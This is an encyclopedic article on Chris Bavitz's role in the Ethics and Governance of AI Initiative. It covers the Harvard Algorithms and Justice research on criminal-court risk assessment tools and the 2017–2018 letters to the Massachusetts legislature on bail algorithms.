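# Chris Bavitz and the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative

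## The initiative and Bavitz's place in it

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative was a philanthropic fund and research program that ran from 2017 to 2022. It was a joint project of Harvard University's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, which studies digital technology and its effects, and the MIT Media Lab. The donors called these two the anchor institutions. Both used the donors' money for their own research and helped decide which other organizations received some of it. Christopher Bavitz, a clinical professor at Harvard Law School, led the part of Berkman Klein's research called "Algorithms and Justice", which dealt with the use of algorithms by governments, especially by criminal courts.

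Bavitz came to the subject from the music business. According to his Harvard Law School faculty biography, *Christopher Bavitz*, he earned a law degree from the University of Michigan in 1998, spent four years litigating copyright and trademark matters, and then became senior director of legal affairs at EMI Music North America. In 2008 he joined Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, where law students earn course credit by doing free legal work for real clients on matters such as online speech, privacy and copyright. He became the clinic's managing director in 2013 and a clinical professor in 2014, according to a second biography, the Berkman Klein Center's *Christopher Bavitz*, and by 2018 he was also one of the center's faculty co-directors. His own practice remained in intellectual property and media law, and he worked on algorithms as additional research.

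### Why the donors acted

Plans for the initiative took shape in 2016. Etulain, Barry and Horváth, who evaluated it in 2022 for the consultancy Caribou Digital, list several events from that year as background. Large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI to do research and recommend good practice. The first fatal crash of a car on autopilot killed its driver. False information spread on social media around the Brexit referendum and the US presidential election. Martin Tisné of Luminate, one of the funders, remembered AI ethics at the time as "a very rapidly moving field that hadn't taken shape at all".

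The remaining event on their list concerned risk assessment tools, which became the main subject of Bavitz's part of the initiative. A risk assessment tool is a statistical instrument, built from records of earlier defendants, that scores how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The judge sees the result as a score, such as 5 out of 7. Courts use many of these tools at the pretrial stage, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention.

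Some courts had used risk scores for decades, Erick Trickey writes in Harvard Law School's *Morality in the Machines*, but their use was growing. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could also consult the scores when deciding prison sentences, even if the defendant could not examine the software. Supporters expected the scores to make courts more efficient and less dependent on individual judges' prejudices. Critics said that a tool built on the records of a biased system can reproduce or magnify that bias.

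In May 2016, the newsroom ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation of the risk scores that courts used in criminal sentencing. Etulain and colleagues credit its reporters with uncovering significant racial bias.

The donors gave their reasons in January 2017, when they announced the fund in a press release from Omidyar Network (2017), the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman named criminal justice among the fields that automated decisions could influence, and objected that the data and code behind those decisions can be "largely invisible". Omidyar wanted developers to think about ethics and accountability from the earliest stages of design. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor and co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center, saw a common thread in "a shift of reasoning and judgment away from people". He thought this was sometimes good,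 because it frees people for other things, and sometimes worrying, because it puts large decisions beyond human understanding.

The donors also did not want to leave the development of AI to engineers and corporations. Grantees and the people who ran the initiative told Etulain and colleagues that it was planned partly as a counterweight to industry. Zittrain told them in 2021 that the advances would come from "whoever has the data or the most PhDs", and that the big technology companies supported more PhDs than the universities did. A fund of some $27 million could not change that balance by itself, but it could pay for work that companies had little reason to do, such as a study of how courts buy and use software.

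Berkman Klein also chose to work on present technology rather than distant possibilities. Urs Gasser, the center's executive director, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Get Smart* that he and his colleagues were "less focused on the longer-term risks of 'Big AI'", meaning the humanlike systems familiar from science fiction. They focused on algorithms and autonomous systems that significantly affect people's lives.

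### Aims and areas of work

The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative's website stated its purpose broadly, as ensuring that automation and machine learning serve "social values of fairness, human autonomy, and justice". The Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* is more practical. It says the fund would pay for projects in any country that help AI develop ethically and for the public's benefit, especially applied research and teaching. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative* gives three aims: research that could guide decision-makers, a network of researchers from different disciplines, and closer relations between industry, universities, civil society and government.

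The list of research areas changed over the years. In an early description the Berkman Klein Center named autonomous vehicles, criminal and social justice, and media and information quality, with global governance, inclusion and transparency as themes that ran across all of them. The initiative's website later had a slightly different set:

- **AI and justice.** Which laws and institutions should govern automated systems in public administration? Could causal modeling, which looks for what brings an outcome about and not only for what tends to accompany it, change the role of such systems in criminal justice?
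- **Information quality.** Can researchers measure the influence of machine learning on public debate, and can they give arguments about disinformation a better empirical footing?
- **Autonomy and interaction.** What moral intuitions do people bring to their dealings with autonomous systems such as driverless cars, and how might engineers build those intuitions in?

By the time of the Berkman Klein Center's *Year in Review 2018–2019*, global governance and inclusion had become a separate research area, next to media and to algorithms and justice. Justice, Bavitz's part of the initiative, is on every one of these lists, which suggests it was one of several main areas throughout.

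### The money

The donors announced $27 million. Hoffman and Omidyar Network each committed $10 million, and the Knight Foundation committed $5 million. The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation and Jim Pallotta, founder of the investment firm Raptor Group, each committed $1 million. The Miami Foundation held the money and handled the daily administration.

Etulain and colleagues give a lower figure for what the initiative raised, $26 million. They list the same $10 million from Hoffman, $10 million from Luminate (the Omidyar side of the fund), $5 million from Knight and $1 million from Hewlett, but omit Pallotta, whose pledge equals the difference. It is not clear from either account whether he withdrew the pledge or paid it in some other way. The safest reading is that $27 million was announced and $26 million was raised.

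The initiative awarded about $23.3 million in grants to 39 grantees for 42 projects. It made these grants in three ways. The anchor institutions received annual grants for their own new and existing projects, Berkman Klein from 2017 to 2019 and the Media Lab in 2017 and 2018. Network grants went to organizations that the initiative's director and the anchor institutions already knew. The remaining grants were awarded through the 2019 AI and the News Challenge, an open call for small and experimental projects on AI in journalism and public information.

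| Route | Awards | Total | Average award | Share of all grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual grants to the anchor institutions | 5 | $14,482,436 | $2.9 million | 62% |
| Network grants | 29 | $8,093,448 | $279,000 | 35% |
| AI and the News Challenge | 7 | $750,000 | $107,000 | 3% |
| All routes | 41 | $23,325,884 | $569,000 | 100% |

The two anchor institutions therefore received about 62% of the grant money, and an average annual grant to one of them was roughly ten times an average network grant. Universities and other academic bodies, including the anchors, received 80% of the total, and advocacy groups received about 5%. One advocacy group, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, used its grant to study pretrial risk assessment, so the fund paid others besides Bavitz and his colleagues to work on that question.

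### Who decided

At first, a small group made the decisions. The Knight Foundation listed eight "principals" of the fund, and Bavitz was not among them. Hoffman, Omidyar and Alberto Ibargüen, Knight's president, came from the donors' side. Joichi Ito, the Media Lab's director, and Tenzin Priyadarshi, who directed its ethics program, came from MIT, and Gasser and Zittrain came from Berkman Klein. The eighth was Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Maryland.

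The fund made its first round of grants in July 2017, giving $1.7 million to seven organizations on four continents. It had no formal steering committee until that October. According to Etulain and colleagues, the committee had 18 members, six of whom could vote, and advised on procedure and the choice of grantees. The committee hired a director, Tim Hwang, who oversaw all the grants and coordinated project selection with Berkman Klein and the Media Lab.

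The founders wanted the initiative to make quick decisions in response to opportunities, without much formal procedure, an approach the evaluators call a "Silicon Valley mindset." The Knight Foundation told prospective applicants early on that it had no plans for an open call, though it welcomed conversations with anyone doing relevant research. This suited a young field in which a few dozen people mostly knew one another. It also meant that, until the 2019 challenge, an organization's chances of funding depended a good deal on whether Hwang or someone at the anchor institutions had heard of it, and that the largest recipients of the money helped pick the smaller ones.

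### Bavitz's role

Carolyn Schmitt gives the most direct description of Bavitz's role, writing that he "leads the Algorithms and Justice track" of Berkman Klein's project within the initiative. Her article for the law school's news site, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence on human rights*, is about a September 2018 report of which Bavitz was the senior author. The Berkman Klein Center's *Annual Report Academic Year 2017–2018* (2020) names the Cyberlaw Clinic, rather than Bavitz, as the leader of the algorithms and justice work. Bavitz managed the clinic, so the two descriptions are consistent. Both come from Harvard, so neither independently confirms the other, but Harvard seems unlikely to be wrong about this.

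In *Morality in the Machines*, Trickey loosely introduces Bavitz as "another leader of the AI initiative's research". In context, this means that he led the work on algorithms and justice, not that he helped to run the whole initiative. According to Harvard Law School, Zittrain and Gasser led the work on media and information quality, and Ito was the point person on autonomous vehicles.

The Berkman Klein Center's review of 2018–2019 also supports this. It lists Gasser as the contact for the initiative and Bavitz as the contact for the Cyberlaw Clinic and for the AGTech Forum, a series of workshops for state attorneys general. This is weaker evidence than Schmitt's sentence, because a contact need not be a leader. According to the center, Ryan Budish, then an assistant research director there, also "led significant initiatives" on AI ethics and governance, so several people shared leadership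 on the Harvard side.

When Bavitz moderated a panel on AI and the courts in October 2017, the Berkman Klein Center (2017) introduced him as managing director of the clinic and a clinical professor, but mentioned no title in the initiative. His two institutional biographies do not mention one either. There is no good basis for calling him co-leader of the initiative as a whole.

Bavitz probably did not also lead MIT's work on criminal justice. The Media Lab had its own team on the subject, Humanizing AI in Law, whose researchers included Chelsea Barabas, Karthik Dinakar and Madars Virza. The Harvard group calls them colleagues and collaborators in *Algorithms and Justice* (2018), the Berkman Klein Center's account of the first year's work. The account names no single head for the Harvard work and uses "we" throughout.

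Some of the work is more clearly attributed to Bavitz. He organized the AGTech Forum with Kira Hessekiel, a researcher at Berkman Klein, and James Tierney of the law school's State Attorney General Clinic. The first workshop, in December 2017, was about privacy and cybersecurity, and the second, in May 2018, was about AI. Trickey also names him as a lead author of the November 2017 letter in which eleven Harvard and MIT researchers urged Massachusetts legislators not to require risk scores in bail decisions.

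## How the algorithms and justice work studied government use of algorithms

Bavitz's team began by asking how a government comes to use an algorithm. Most of the public argument was about whether the software's scores were accurate or racially biased. The team thought the officials who bought the software and the judges who used it needed study too. In July 2018 the Berkman Klein Center published an account of the team's first year, which included a four-step map of the adoption process. Most of the team's later work concerns one or more of those steps.

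### From developer to defendant

Government use of an algorithm involves four steps: development, procurement, deployment and impact. A developer, often a private company, builds a tool, and a government office buys or licenses it. Officials use the tool in their work, and their decisions affect the people in their jurisdiction. The team matched legal questions to these steps and looked at each step for a gap it could fill.

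| Step | Main legal question | What the team found missing |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Contracting: how should officials deal with private developers? | Information about existing tools, collected in one place |
| Procurement | Contracting: what should the purchase agreement require? | Guidance for the officials who choose tools |
| Deployment | Due process: can defendants see and contest the basis of a decision? | Rules for the judges and other officials who use the results |
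| Impact | Equal protection: do the decisions disadvantage a constitutionally protected group? | Long-term studies, so that offices can change a tool that works badly |

*Assessing the Assessments* (2018), by Bavitz, Bookman and colleagues, describes how Kentucky's bail tool went through all four steps. In 2011 the state legislature required courts to release defendants before trial if they posed a low risk of flight or danger. This required sorting defendants by risk, and state institutions adopted a risk assessment tool to do it. Judges received the results but kept a good deal of discretion over how to use them.

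Megan Stevenson, a professor at George Mason University, studied the effects in 2017. Within each county, white and black defendants benefited about equally. Statewide, however, release rates rose more for white defendants, because judges were more likely to relax their bail practices in counties with a high proportion of white defendants. An audit of the software alone would have missed this disparity, which came from how judges used it. At the beginning of 2017, Kentucky started requiring judges to release without money bail anyone who faced a low-level charge and had a low or moderate score. Bavitz and colleagues thought this might narrow the differences between counties, but they had no results to report.

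The team acknowledged that its map was limited by a "very descriptive" approach, which followed the way governments already adopt tools and proposed only "relatively subtle tweaks". Computer scientists who work with lawyers tend to ask early on what the system should optimize. The team found that in criminal justice this question often leads back to the purpose of punishment, which a map of how governments buy and use tools cannot settle. Colleagues at the Media Lab took up this more radical line in "Interventions over Predictions", a paper on what risk assessment is for. Dividing the work this way was sensible, but it meant that none of the map's four steps is a decision about whether to have a tool at all.

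### Why procurement mattered most

By the end of the first year, the team saw procurement as pivotal, partly because many opportunities to revise a tool, or to change how an office introduces it, depend on agreements that officials sign before anyone uses it. While reading about government programs and talking to people in them, the team had also noticed that many problems began with vague goals. Offices had not decided what success would look like or how to measure it, and buying a tool gives them an occasion to decide both.

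The officials who buy these tools are often poorly equipped to choose them. Some states give the job to an expert body such as a sentencing commission, but Bavitz and colleagues write that it more commonly goes to generalists who buy "everything from stationery to uniforms". According to David Weinberger's paraphrase in *Algorithmic fairness*, his live blog of a panel on AI and justice, Bavitz said his project had been discussing what these buyers need to ask. Zittrain, who was on the panel, could not see why a government would want to leave such tools to commercial companies.

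The team also considered formal standards. Experts could set technical requirements for transparency and the control of bias, and governments could refuse to buy any tool that failed to meet them. Someone would first have to audit the tools and certify that they complied. The Berkman Klein Center expected this to be especially difficult for AI because the systems are complex and often opaque. It proposed studying how fields such as privacy or health and safety handle certification, but did not offer a certification scheme itself.

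### What happened in four states

*Assessing the Assessments*, published in December 2018, is the team's most detailed work on procurement. Bavitz wrote it with Sam Bookman, Jonathan Eubank, Kira Hessekiel and Vivek Krishnamurthy. Their names are listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who wrote what. The five relied on existing studies, court decisions and public records, and covered Kentucky, Wisconsin, California and Pennsylvania.

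In Wisconsin, judges and court officials led the adoption of risk assessment. Under a pilot program that began in 2006, eight counties gave judges risk scores before sentencing, in the hope of keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. Each county chose its own tool, and several, including La Crosse County, chose COMPAS, a commercial product originally meant to help corrections agencies manage their cases. In 2009 the legislature required risk assessment, but only for deciding who should get community services after conviction. Nothing formally limited the use of COMPAS at sentencing until the state supreme court's 2016 ruling in State v. Loomis.

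A La Crosse court had used COMPAS when it sentenced Loomis to six years in prison for his part in a drive-by shooting. The supreme court allowed this because the score was not the only basis for the sentence. But it barred judges from using COMPAS to set a prison term, and it required a five-part written warning in any report to the judge that included a score. The warning had to include the fact that nobody had yet completed a study checking the tool's predictions against what later happened to defendants in Wisconsin. Bavitz and colleagues asked why Wisconsin had used such a tool for ten years before anyone set rules for it. They did not take a side on the ruling.

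California left the choice to its counties, which by 2017 were using nearly a dozen pretrial tools. Human Rights Watch found that in Santa Cruz County in 2015, judges agreed with 84% of one tool's recommendations to detain a defendant but only 47% of its recommendations to release one. Even an accurate tool may do little to reduce detention if judges follow it mainly when it recommends detention. In 2017 a judicial working group recommended that the state abolish money bail and rely on a validated tool. The group wanted the tool's factors and algorithm to be transparent and the tool to be free of "implicit or explicit bias", but did not specify how to measure bias.

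Pennsylvania tried to build its own sentencing tool after a 2010 law required the state's sentencing commission to develop one. The tool used only facts that a defendant could not change, such as age, gender and prior convictions, including those from juvenile court, so it gave no credit to people who had since reformed. It did not use race, but some of the convictions it counted were likely to be more common among African Americans, partly because of how the police had treated them. The commission had at one point planned to use arrest records, which would have made this disparity worse, and some community groups did not learn that it had gone back to convictions. It had held public hearings from an early stage, but so few people came that it had to extend the comment deadline. Opposition then delayed a vote from June to December 2018.

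*Assessing the Assessments* ends its account of Pennsylvania at that point, with the outcome uncertain. The commission adopted the tool in 2019, and courts began using it in July 2020, according to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of how judges resisted it. By then the commission had greatly pared it down. The judge sees only "Additional Information" for a defendant with a low or high score, and "NA" for everyone else.

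Only two of the report's four cases, Kentucky and California, concern bail. The others concern sentencing, so the report is a slightly uneven guide for an official choosing a bail tool, though its main lessons apply to both. Bavitz and colleagues advised states to decide early which facts a tool may not use, especially facts that stand in for race or poverty. They also advised states to tell judges how to weigh the scores and to train them repeatedly. Wisconsin had signed a non-disclosure agreement with a developer, but Bavitz and colleagues urged states to use their buying power to demand openness and contracts that let them alter a tool after seeing how it works.

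### Four questions for officials

Bavitz and colleagues first looked at several existing kinds of impact assessment. A human rights assessment, for example, checks a project against minimum standards, so an official cannot use it to choose the better of two tools that both pass. The group then proposed four questions that an official could ask about any tool's accuracy, fairness, interpretability and operability.

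**Accuracy.** A tool should predict at least as well as any method without an algorithm, such as structured expert judgment. Even some of the most widely used tools get only 0.65 to 0.75 on a measure called the area under the curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect tool would give 1. Officials should look for independent validation studies and not assume that a tool that works in one state will work in theirs. California's corrections department had concluded that COMPAS was not accurate enough there, even if it was elsewhere.

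Officials have to choose a definition of fairness, because the common ones can conflict. ProPublica's investigation found that COMPAS predicted reoffending equally well for black and white defendants. But among those who did not reoffend, it had labeled 42% of black defendants as likely to do so, compared with 22% of white defendants.

An example shows how both can be true. Suppose a tool assesses two groups of 100 people, and the police later rearrest 50 people in the first group and 25 in the second. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the people who are later rearrested, and two-thirds of its flags are correct. In the first group it flags 60 people, including 20 of the 50 who are not rearrested, so its false alarm rate is 40%. In the second it flags 30 people, including 10 of the 75 who are not rearrested, so the rate is 13%. To make the false alarm rates equal, the developer would have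 to make one of the other two measures unequal. Bavitz and colleagues say policymakers must make this choice in public and should not leave it to developers. They also note that Human Rights Watch wanted to abandon the tools because it might never be possible to remove the bias.

**Interpretability.** Defendants need to know their score and the factors behind it in case the information is wrong, the tool is unreliable, or they have a good response, such as evidence that an old drug problem is over. Judges need to know exactly what the score predicts. A forecast of reoffending over five years is not much use in a bail decision, which concerns only the time until trial.

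**Operability.** Some tools require answers to hundreds of questions, and small differences in wording can affect the answers. A defendant may answer "do you use drugs?" differently from "are you using drugs at the moment?" An office needs the money to buy the tool and the staff and money to run it for years.

These aims can conflict. A tool that draws on many changing facts about a defendant may predict better than a short checklist, but it is harder to explain and to run. Bavitz and colleagues left officials to decide how to balance the aims. They also declined to endorse or reject the tools in principle, and called their questions a starting point. That description seems right, because the questions would help an official spot a bad tool but include no threshold for deciding that a tool is good enough.

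### The database of tools

An official who wanted to ask these questions first had to find out what tools existed. The team decided early to build a database of risk assessment tools, and spent months choosing its contents with researchers and advocates. The database was to hold public information on each tool's design and use, and on related court cases and regulation. It would not usually give access to the tools themselves, which many researchers wanted and which companies often kept secret. The Berkman Klein Center credits the project to the team, without singling out Bavitz.

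The center planned to open the database at the end of summer 2018. It was in use by about the summer of 2020, when Dylan Doyle-Burke, Janna Huang and Jenny Lee, students at the center's summer institute, made a podcast episode about it. According to their summary on *Predictive Policing*, a web page of student projects, the database covered tools for pretrial, sentencing and parole decisions. It is unclear exactly when the database opened, how many tools it included, or whether anyone still maintains it.

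### Explanation and human rights

Courts expect reasons for a decision, and the team had suspected from the start that AI might not meet this expectation. A system that weighs thousands of factors may have no reasons that a person can understand. A working group of computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists addressed the problem in a November 2017 paper, "Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation". Its lead authors were Finale Doshi-Velez, a Harvard computer scientist, and Mason Kortz of the Berkman Klein Center. Bavitz was one of eight co-authors.

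The paper argues that the conflict is smaller than it looks. The law need not require a record of every calculation an AI system makes, just as it does not require human decision-makers to describe their brain activity. A useful explanation shows which factors mattered in a particular case and whether changing one would have changed the result. Engineers can often find this out without examining the system's internal workings. For example, they could change one entry in a defendant's record, such as a missed court date, leave everything else the same, and see whether the score falls. They would not have to publish the code, so a company could keep its trade secrets.

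The law tends to demand an explanation only when a decision affects someone other than the decision-maker, there is some reason to suspect an error, and finding the error would do some good. Explanations take effort to produce, and statistical evidence about a system's performance or a mathematical guarantee is sometimes a better check. Doshi-Velez, Kortz and their co-authors concluded that, for now, the law should hold AI systems to roughly the same standard of explanation as people.

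Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist known for her work on fairness and privacy, said at Bavitz's panel, in Weinberger's paraphrase, that asking whether some easy change would lead to a different outcome is very different from asking why the system classified a person in a certain way. It is useful for a defendant to learn from this method that keeping one more court date would have lowered the score, but the defendant still may not know why the tool gives court dates so much weight.

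The team's early work focused on American constitutional law, but it soon broadened its scope. The center worked with the Canadian government's Digital Inclusion Lab to examine AI in light of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The September 2018 human rights report, with Bavitz as senior author, was part of this line of work. The center also joined SIENNA, a European Union research project on the ethics of new technologies, and agreed to map the relevant US law for it. There is no evidence that Bavitz was personally involved in SIENNA.

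### The forum for attorneys general

The AGTech Forum took the team's work directly to officials. A state attorney general's office has two reasons to care about algorithms, because it enforces the law against companies and represents the state agencies that buy those companies' products. Yet it usually lacks the technical experts and rule-making powers of a federal regulator. Tierney, a former attorney general of Maine, proposed the meetings to Bavitz and Zittrain, according to Harvard Law School's *The Law and the Digital World*. Bavitz led the forum with advice from Tierney and Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer and former official at the Federal Communications Commission, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *AGTech Forum* page.

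The forum held private, invitation-only meetings at Harvard twice a year. By April 2019 it had met four times, and 36 attorneys general had sent lawyers to at least one meeting. Harvard Law School describes the meeting of February and March 2019 as a symposium on privacy and cybersecurity, and counts two meetings on that subject and two on AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *2018-2019 Annual Report* (2020) says that both meetings that academic year were about AI, but this seems to be a mistake.

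Grants helped pay for travel. The officials could learn about new products without facing lobbyists from companies they might later have to sue. Bavitz said the organizers had tried to keep the meetings free of "commercial interests on any side", but the center also invited some technologists and lawyers from companies.

The team wrote a primer for the May 2018 meeting, the *AGTech Forum Briefing Book* (Hessekiel, Kim and colleagues, 2018). It introduces AI and the places where an attorney general's staff might encounter it, including consumer devices, criminal forensics and systems the state buys. The *Briefing Book* describes its goal as "modest". Bavitz is listed last of the five authors, after four names in alphabetical order, which may mean that he supervised the work and the others did most of the writing.

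At the meeting, the officials worked through hypothetical cases involving AI. There is little evidence that any of this changed what they did later, and it consists mostly of their own impressions. Sara Cable, who directed data privacy and security for the Massachusetts attorney general, said the sessions on AI had given her ideas for future action. She said algorithmic discrimination "is an issue a state AG can do something about".

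## The letters to the Massachusetts legislature on bail algorithms

In the fall of 2017, the Massachusetts Senate was working on a large criminal justice bill, Senate Bill 2185. One section would have brought risk assessment into the state's bail hearings, which gave Bavitz and his colleagues a chance to influence the decision to adopt it.

### What the Senate bill would have required

The Massachusetts Senate bill *An Act relative to criminal justice reform* came out of committee on October 19, 2017, and passed the Senate on October 27. Section 182 required the state's pretrial services to "create or choose" a risk assessment tool to help judges decide whether to release or detain a defendant, if the legislature funded it. The tool would have to be tested and validated in Massachusetts to find and remove unintended bias by race, gender or economic status. The Senate also adopted two amendments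 on openness, one of which required public statistics on pretrial services. The other, Amendment 147, made the tool's risk factors, data, validation and bias audits public records, and let defendants demand them in their own cases.

The plan came soon after Brangan v. Commonwealth, an August 2017 ruling in which the state's highest court held that judges must consider what a defendant can afford and must give reasons if they set bail higher than that. The court also repeated that the purpose of bail in Massachusetts is to bring defendants back to court. A prosecutor who thinks a defendant is dangerous has to request a separate hearing. Many existing tools therefore did not fit Massachusetts bail law well, because they predict new arrests as well as missed court dates.

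### The first letter

On November 9, eleven researchers from Harvard and MIT wrote to the legislators. Most of them worked in the initiative, but they signed as individuals. They included Bavitz, Zittrain, Gasser, Ito, Dwork and the MIT professor Ronald Rivest. In *An Open Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature*, Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues (2017) conceded that risk assessment tools may have a place in criminal justice, and that "in some cases, and by some measures" they may do better than the status quo. But they objected that the bill dealt with a complicated subject in a "cursory" way.

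The signatories asked for serious study, ideally before the legislature required a tool, or at least before anyone built or bought one. So the first letter did not quite oppose a mandate. The legislature could have kept Section 182 and still met their minimum request by adding a period of study first.

The signatories' first demand concerned bias, which the bill addressed in a single sentence. They wanted the state to choose explicit fairness criteria and write rules for facts that stand in for race or class. California, an early adopter of pretrial tools, was then considering a bill to remove housing and employment status from them, which would force its counties to alter tools already in use. The signatories thought Massachusetts should settle these questions before adopting its own tools.

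They also warned of trade-offs between fairness and accuracy that no tool can overcome. For example, the dispute over COMPAS had already shown that a tool can be equally reliable for two groups and still raise more false alarms in one. Suppose the police later rearrest 500 of 1,000 defendants in one group and 200 of 1,000 in another. In each group, a tool flags 60% of the people who are rearrested, and 60% of its flags are correct. It wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in the first group who are not rearrested (40%), but only 80 of the 800 in the second (10%).

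A formula shows how large the gap must be. Let *p* be the share of a group that the police rearrest, *c* the share of those people that the tool catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are right. Then:

false alarm rate = *c* × *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v*

If *c* and *v* are the same for both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) can differ. This ratio is 1 in the first group and 1/4 in the second, so the first group's false alarm rate is four times as high. The false alarm rates would be equal only if the groups had equal rearrest rates, or if the tool caught nobody or never raised a false alarm.

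This is a conflict between fairness criteria, whereas the signatories wrote about a conflict between fairness and accuracy. But closing the gap between the groups can also make the tool less accurate. Suppose the developer flags fewer people in the first group until that group's false alarm rate is also 10%, and 60% of the flags are still right. The tool now wrongly flags 50 people, rightly flags only 75, and misses 425, so its errors in that group rise from 400 to 475. In practice, a stricter cutoff would probably make the remaining flags more reliable, which would make this increase smaller, but a flag would then mean something different in each group.

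Second, the signatories demanded clear rules on validation. They wanted each jurisdiction to compare the tool's predictions with what happened to defendants there, and to test regularly whether the tool's errors fell more heavily on some groups. They also wanted outside researchers to have access to the data and algorithms, and an independent group, "possibly a standing commission", to oversee the checks.

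Third, the signatories said the state should decide how judges and others would use the scores. They pointed out that a label such as "high risk" is "a matter of policy, not math". A tool may estimate that a defendant has a 20% chance of missing court, for example, but someone must still decide whether 20% is high. They also asked for continual training, records that would allow later audits, and a pretrial agency independent of the probation department, where the Senate had planned to put pretrial services.

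The fourth demand was to separate the different risks. A person who may miss a hearing because of mental illness poses a different problem from a person who may commit a violent crime, and a judge might set different conditions of release for each. The signatories wrote that most pretrial tools did not distinguish the risks well enough. After Brangan, a Massachusetts judge who set bail on a score that mixed flight risk with danger could also be breaking the law.

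Finally, the signatories asked the state to consider building its own risk assessment tool, and to set firm procurement rules if it bought one. They compared the choice to the purchase of electronic voting machines after the disputed presidential election of 2000. Nearly twenty years later, many local governments still had bad contracts with a few vendors, some of which used intellectual property claims to hinder audits. The signatories saw strong arguments for developing risk assessment tools publicly and sharing the results between jurisdictions. They welcomed Amendment 147 but wanted the state to go further. Of their requests, the one about building or buying a tool is closest to the Harvard team's own research on how governments buy and use tools.

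### The second letter and the new law

The House passed a different bill. While a conference committee of both chambers worked to reconcile the two, ten researchers sent a second letter. Dwork and Rivest did not sign this one, and Mason Kortz of the Cyberlaw Clinic joined the signers. Cullen O'Keefe, a student at the clinic, helped prepare it, according to the Cyberlaw Clinic's *Clinic Staffers Join Letter to MA Legislators* (2018).

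This time Barabas, Bavitz and colleagues opposed a mandate outright, writing in *Follow-up Letter to the Members of the Massachusetts Legislature* that the right approach was "not a mandate in favor of adoption" and that it was time for study. They argued that the technology was changing quickly, that nobody yet understood its consequences well, and that institutional inertia might make a tool hard to abandon. Inertia is the most persuasive of these reasons, because it makes an early mistake worse than a delay.

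The governor signed the final law on April 13, 2018, according to a memorandum from the Massachusetts District Court (2018). The law left out the Senate's tool mandate. Section 220 instead created a commission to study bail, including whether "risk assessment factors" could help judges decide whom to release. The law also wrote the main rules of Brangan into statute and required pretrial services to develop programs that reduce unnecessary detention and to remind defendants of their court dates.

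### Whether the letters changed the law

Etulain and colleagues count this as one of the initiative's effects on policy, writing that the legislation was modified "in line with their recommendations". The legislation did change in that way, but the evidence that the letters caused the change is weak. It comes from the two anchor institutions' own reports to their funders and an interview with Ito, who signed both letters. The legislative dates also leave less room for the letters to have influenced the legislation than this account implies.

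| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 27, 2017 | The Senate passes its bill, with a tool mandate |
| November 6, 2017 | A House committee's draft has no tool mandate in its bail sections |
| November 9, 2017 | Eleven researchers send the first letter |
| November 13–14, 2017 | The House adopts its bill, with a study commission |
| February 2018 | Ten researchers send the second letter |
| April 13, 2018 | The governor signs the law, with a study commission |

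The bail sections of the House draft mostly restated Brangan. The draft came out three days before the first letter, so the letter cannot explain why the House committee left out the mandate. The second letter came too late to explain the study commission, because the Massachusetts House's *An Act Relative to Criminal Justice Reform* already included a commission with the same 19 seats and nearly the same list of questions as the one in the final law.

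The Massachusetts Bail Fund, a charity that pays bail for poor defendants, also lobbied the legislature. It joined 21 other organizations in asking every member of the House to leave existing bail law alone. It then asked its supporters to oppose Amendment 187, which would have added a tool mandate to the House bill, and cited the researchers' letter as support. The letter may therefore have helped keep that amendment out. The fund went further than the researchers, because it considered any such tool a form of profiling. It also said its own data showed that defendants came to court anyway. One of its volunteers wrote in a comment on a state senator's website that only 10 people had forfeited bail in almost 300 closed cases.

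The fund also opposed two amendments to create a standing bail commission, because most of its members would be legislators or law enforcement officials. So the study commission was closer to what the researchers wanted than to what the fund wanted, which is some evidence that the letter had influence. But a proposed order of the Massachusetts House (2017) set the deadline for amendments at 5 p.m. on November 9, the date of the letter, so legislators had probably thought of a commission before they read the letter.

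State senator Will Brownsberger's *Bail Reform in the Criminal Justice Package* (2017), rewritten in April 2018 to explain the final law, is the only detailed account from inside the legislature. The Senate had tried to give judges a new "road map" for bail decisions, based on a draft by court staff. Brownsberger describes a "continuing drum beat of negative feedback" from people he had expected to support it. The senators came to fear that judges would impose many more conditions on unconvicted defendants, and with no time to vet another plan, they fell back on something close to the House bill. Brownsberger mentions neither the letters nor risk assessment tools. The letters probably gave opponents of a mandate some expert support, but the House was already moving toward the opponents' position, and the Senate had other reasons to follow.

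### What the commission recommended

The commission met six times in 2019 and issued its report on December 31. It concluded that it "does not recommend the use of risk assessment tools at this time".

The main reason was that Massachusetts did not seem to have the problem the tools are supposed to solve. According to the special commission on bail's *Final Report of the Special Commission to Evaluate Policies and Procedures* (2019), judges' decisions in 2016 led to the detention of only about 9% of defendants before trial, and 86% of those released made all their court dates. The commission also worried that tools built on arrest records would reproduce bias, and that companies' secrecy would make scores hard to challenge. It also objected on legal grounds that, because bail in Massachusetts concerns only the defendant's return to court, a judge setting bail could use a prediction of missed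 court dates but not of new crime.

These arguments overlap with those in the letters, though the commission does not cite the letters in its discussion of the tools. The commission had at least one personal connection to the signers. Colin Doyle, a Harvard Law School attorney who briefed the commission and supplied the figures for 2016, also worked on the subject with Chelsea Barabas and Karthik Dinakar of the Media Lab, who had both signed the two letters. Gina Vincent, a psychologist at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, gave the other briefing.

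The commission may have been too comfortable with the existing system. In its own data on defendants with bail set, 19.1% of non-white defendants faced bail above $5,000, compared with 11.3% of white defendants. These figures do not adjust for the charges, so they do not prove bias, but they suggest that the question of bias remains even without an algorithm.

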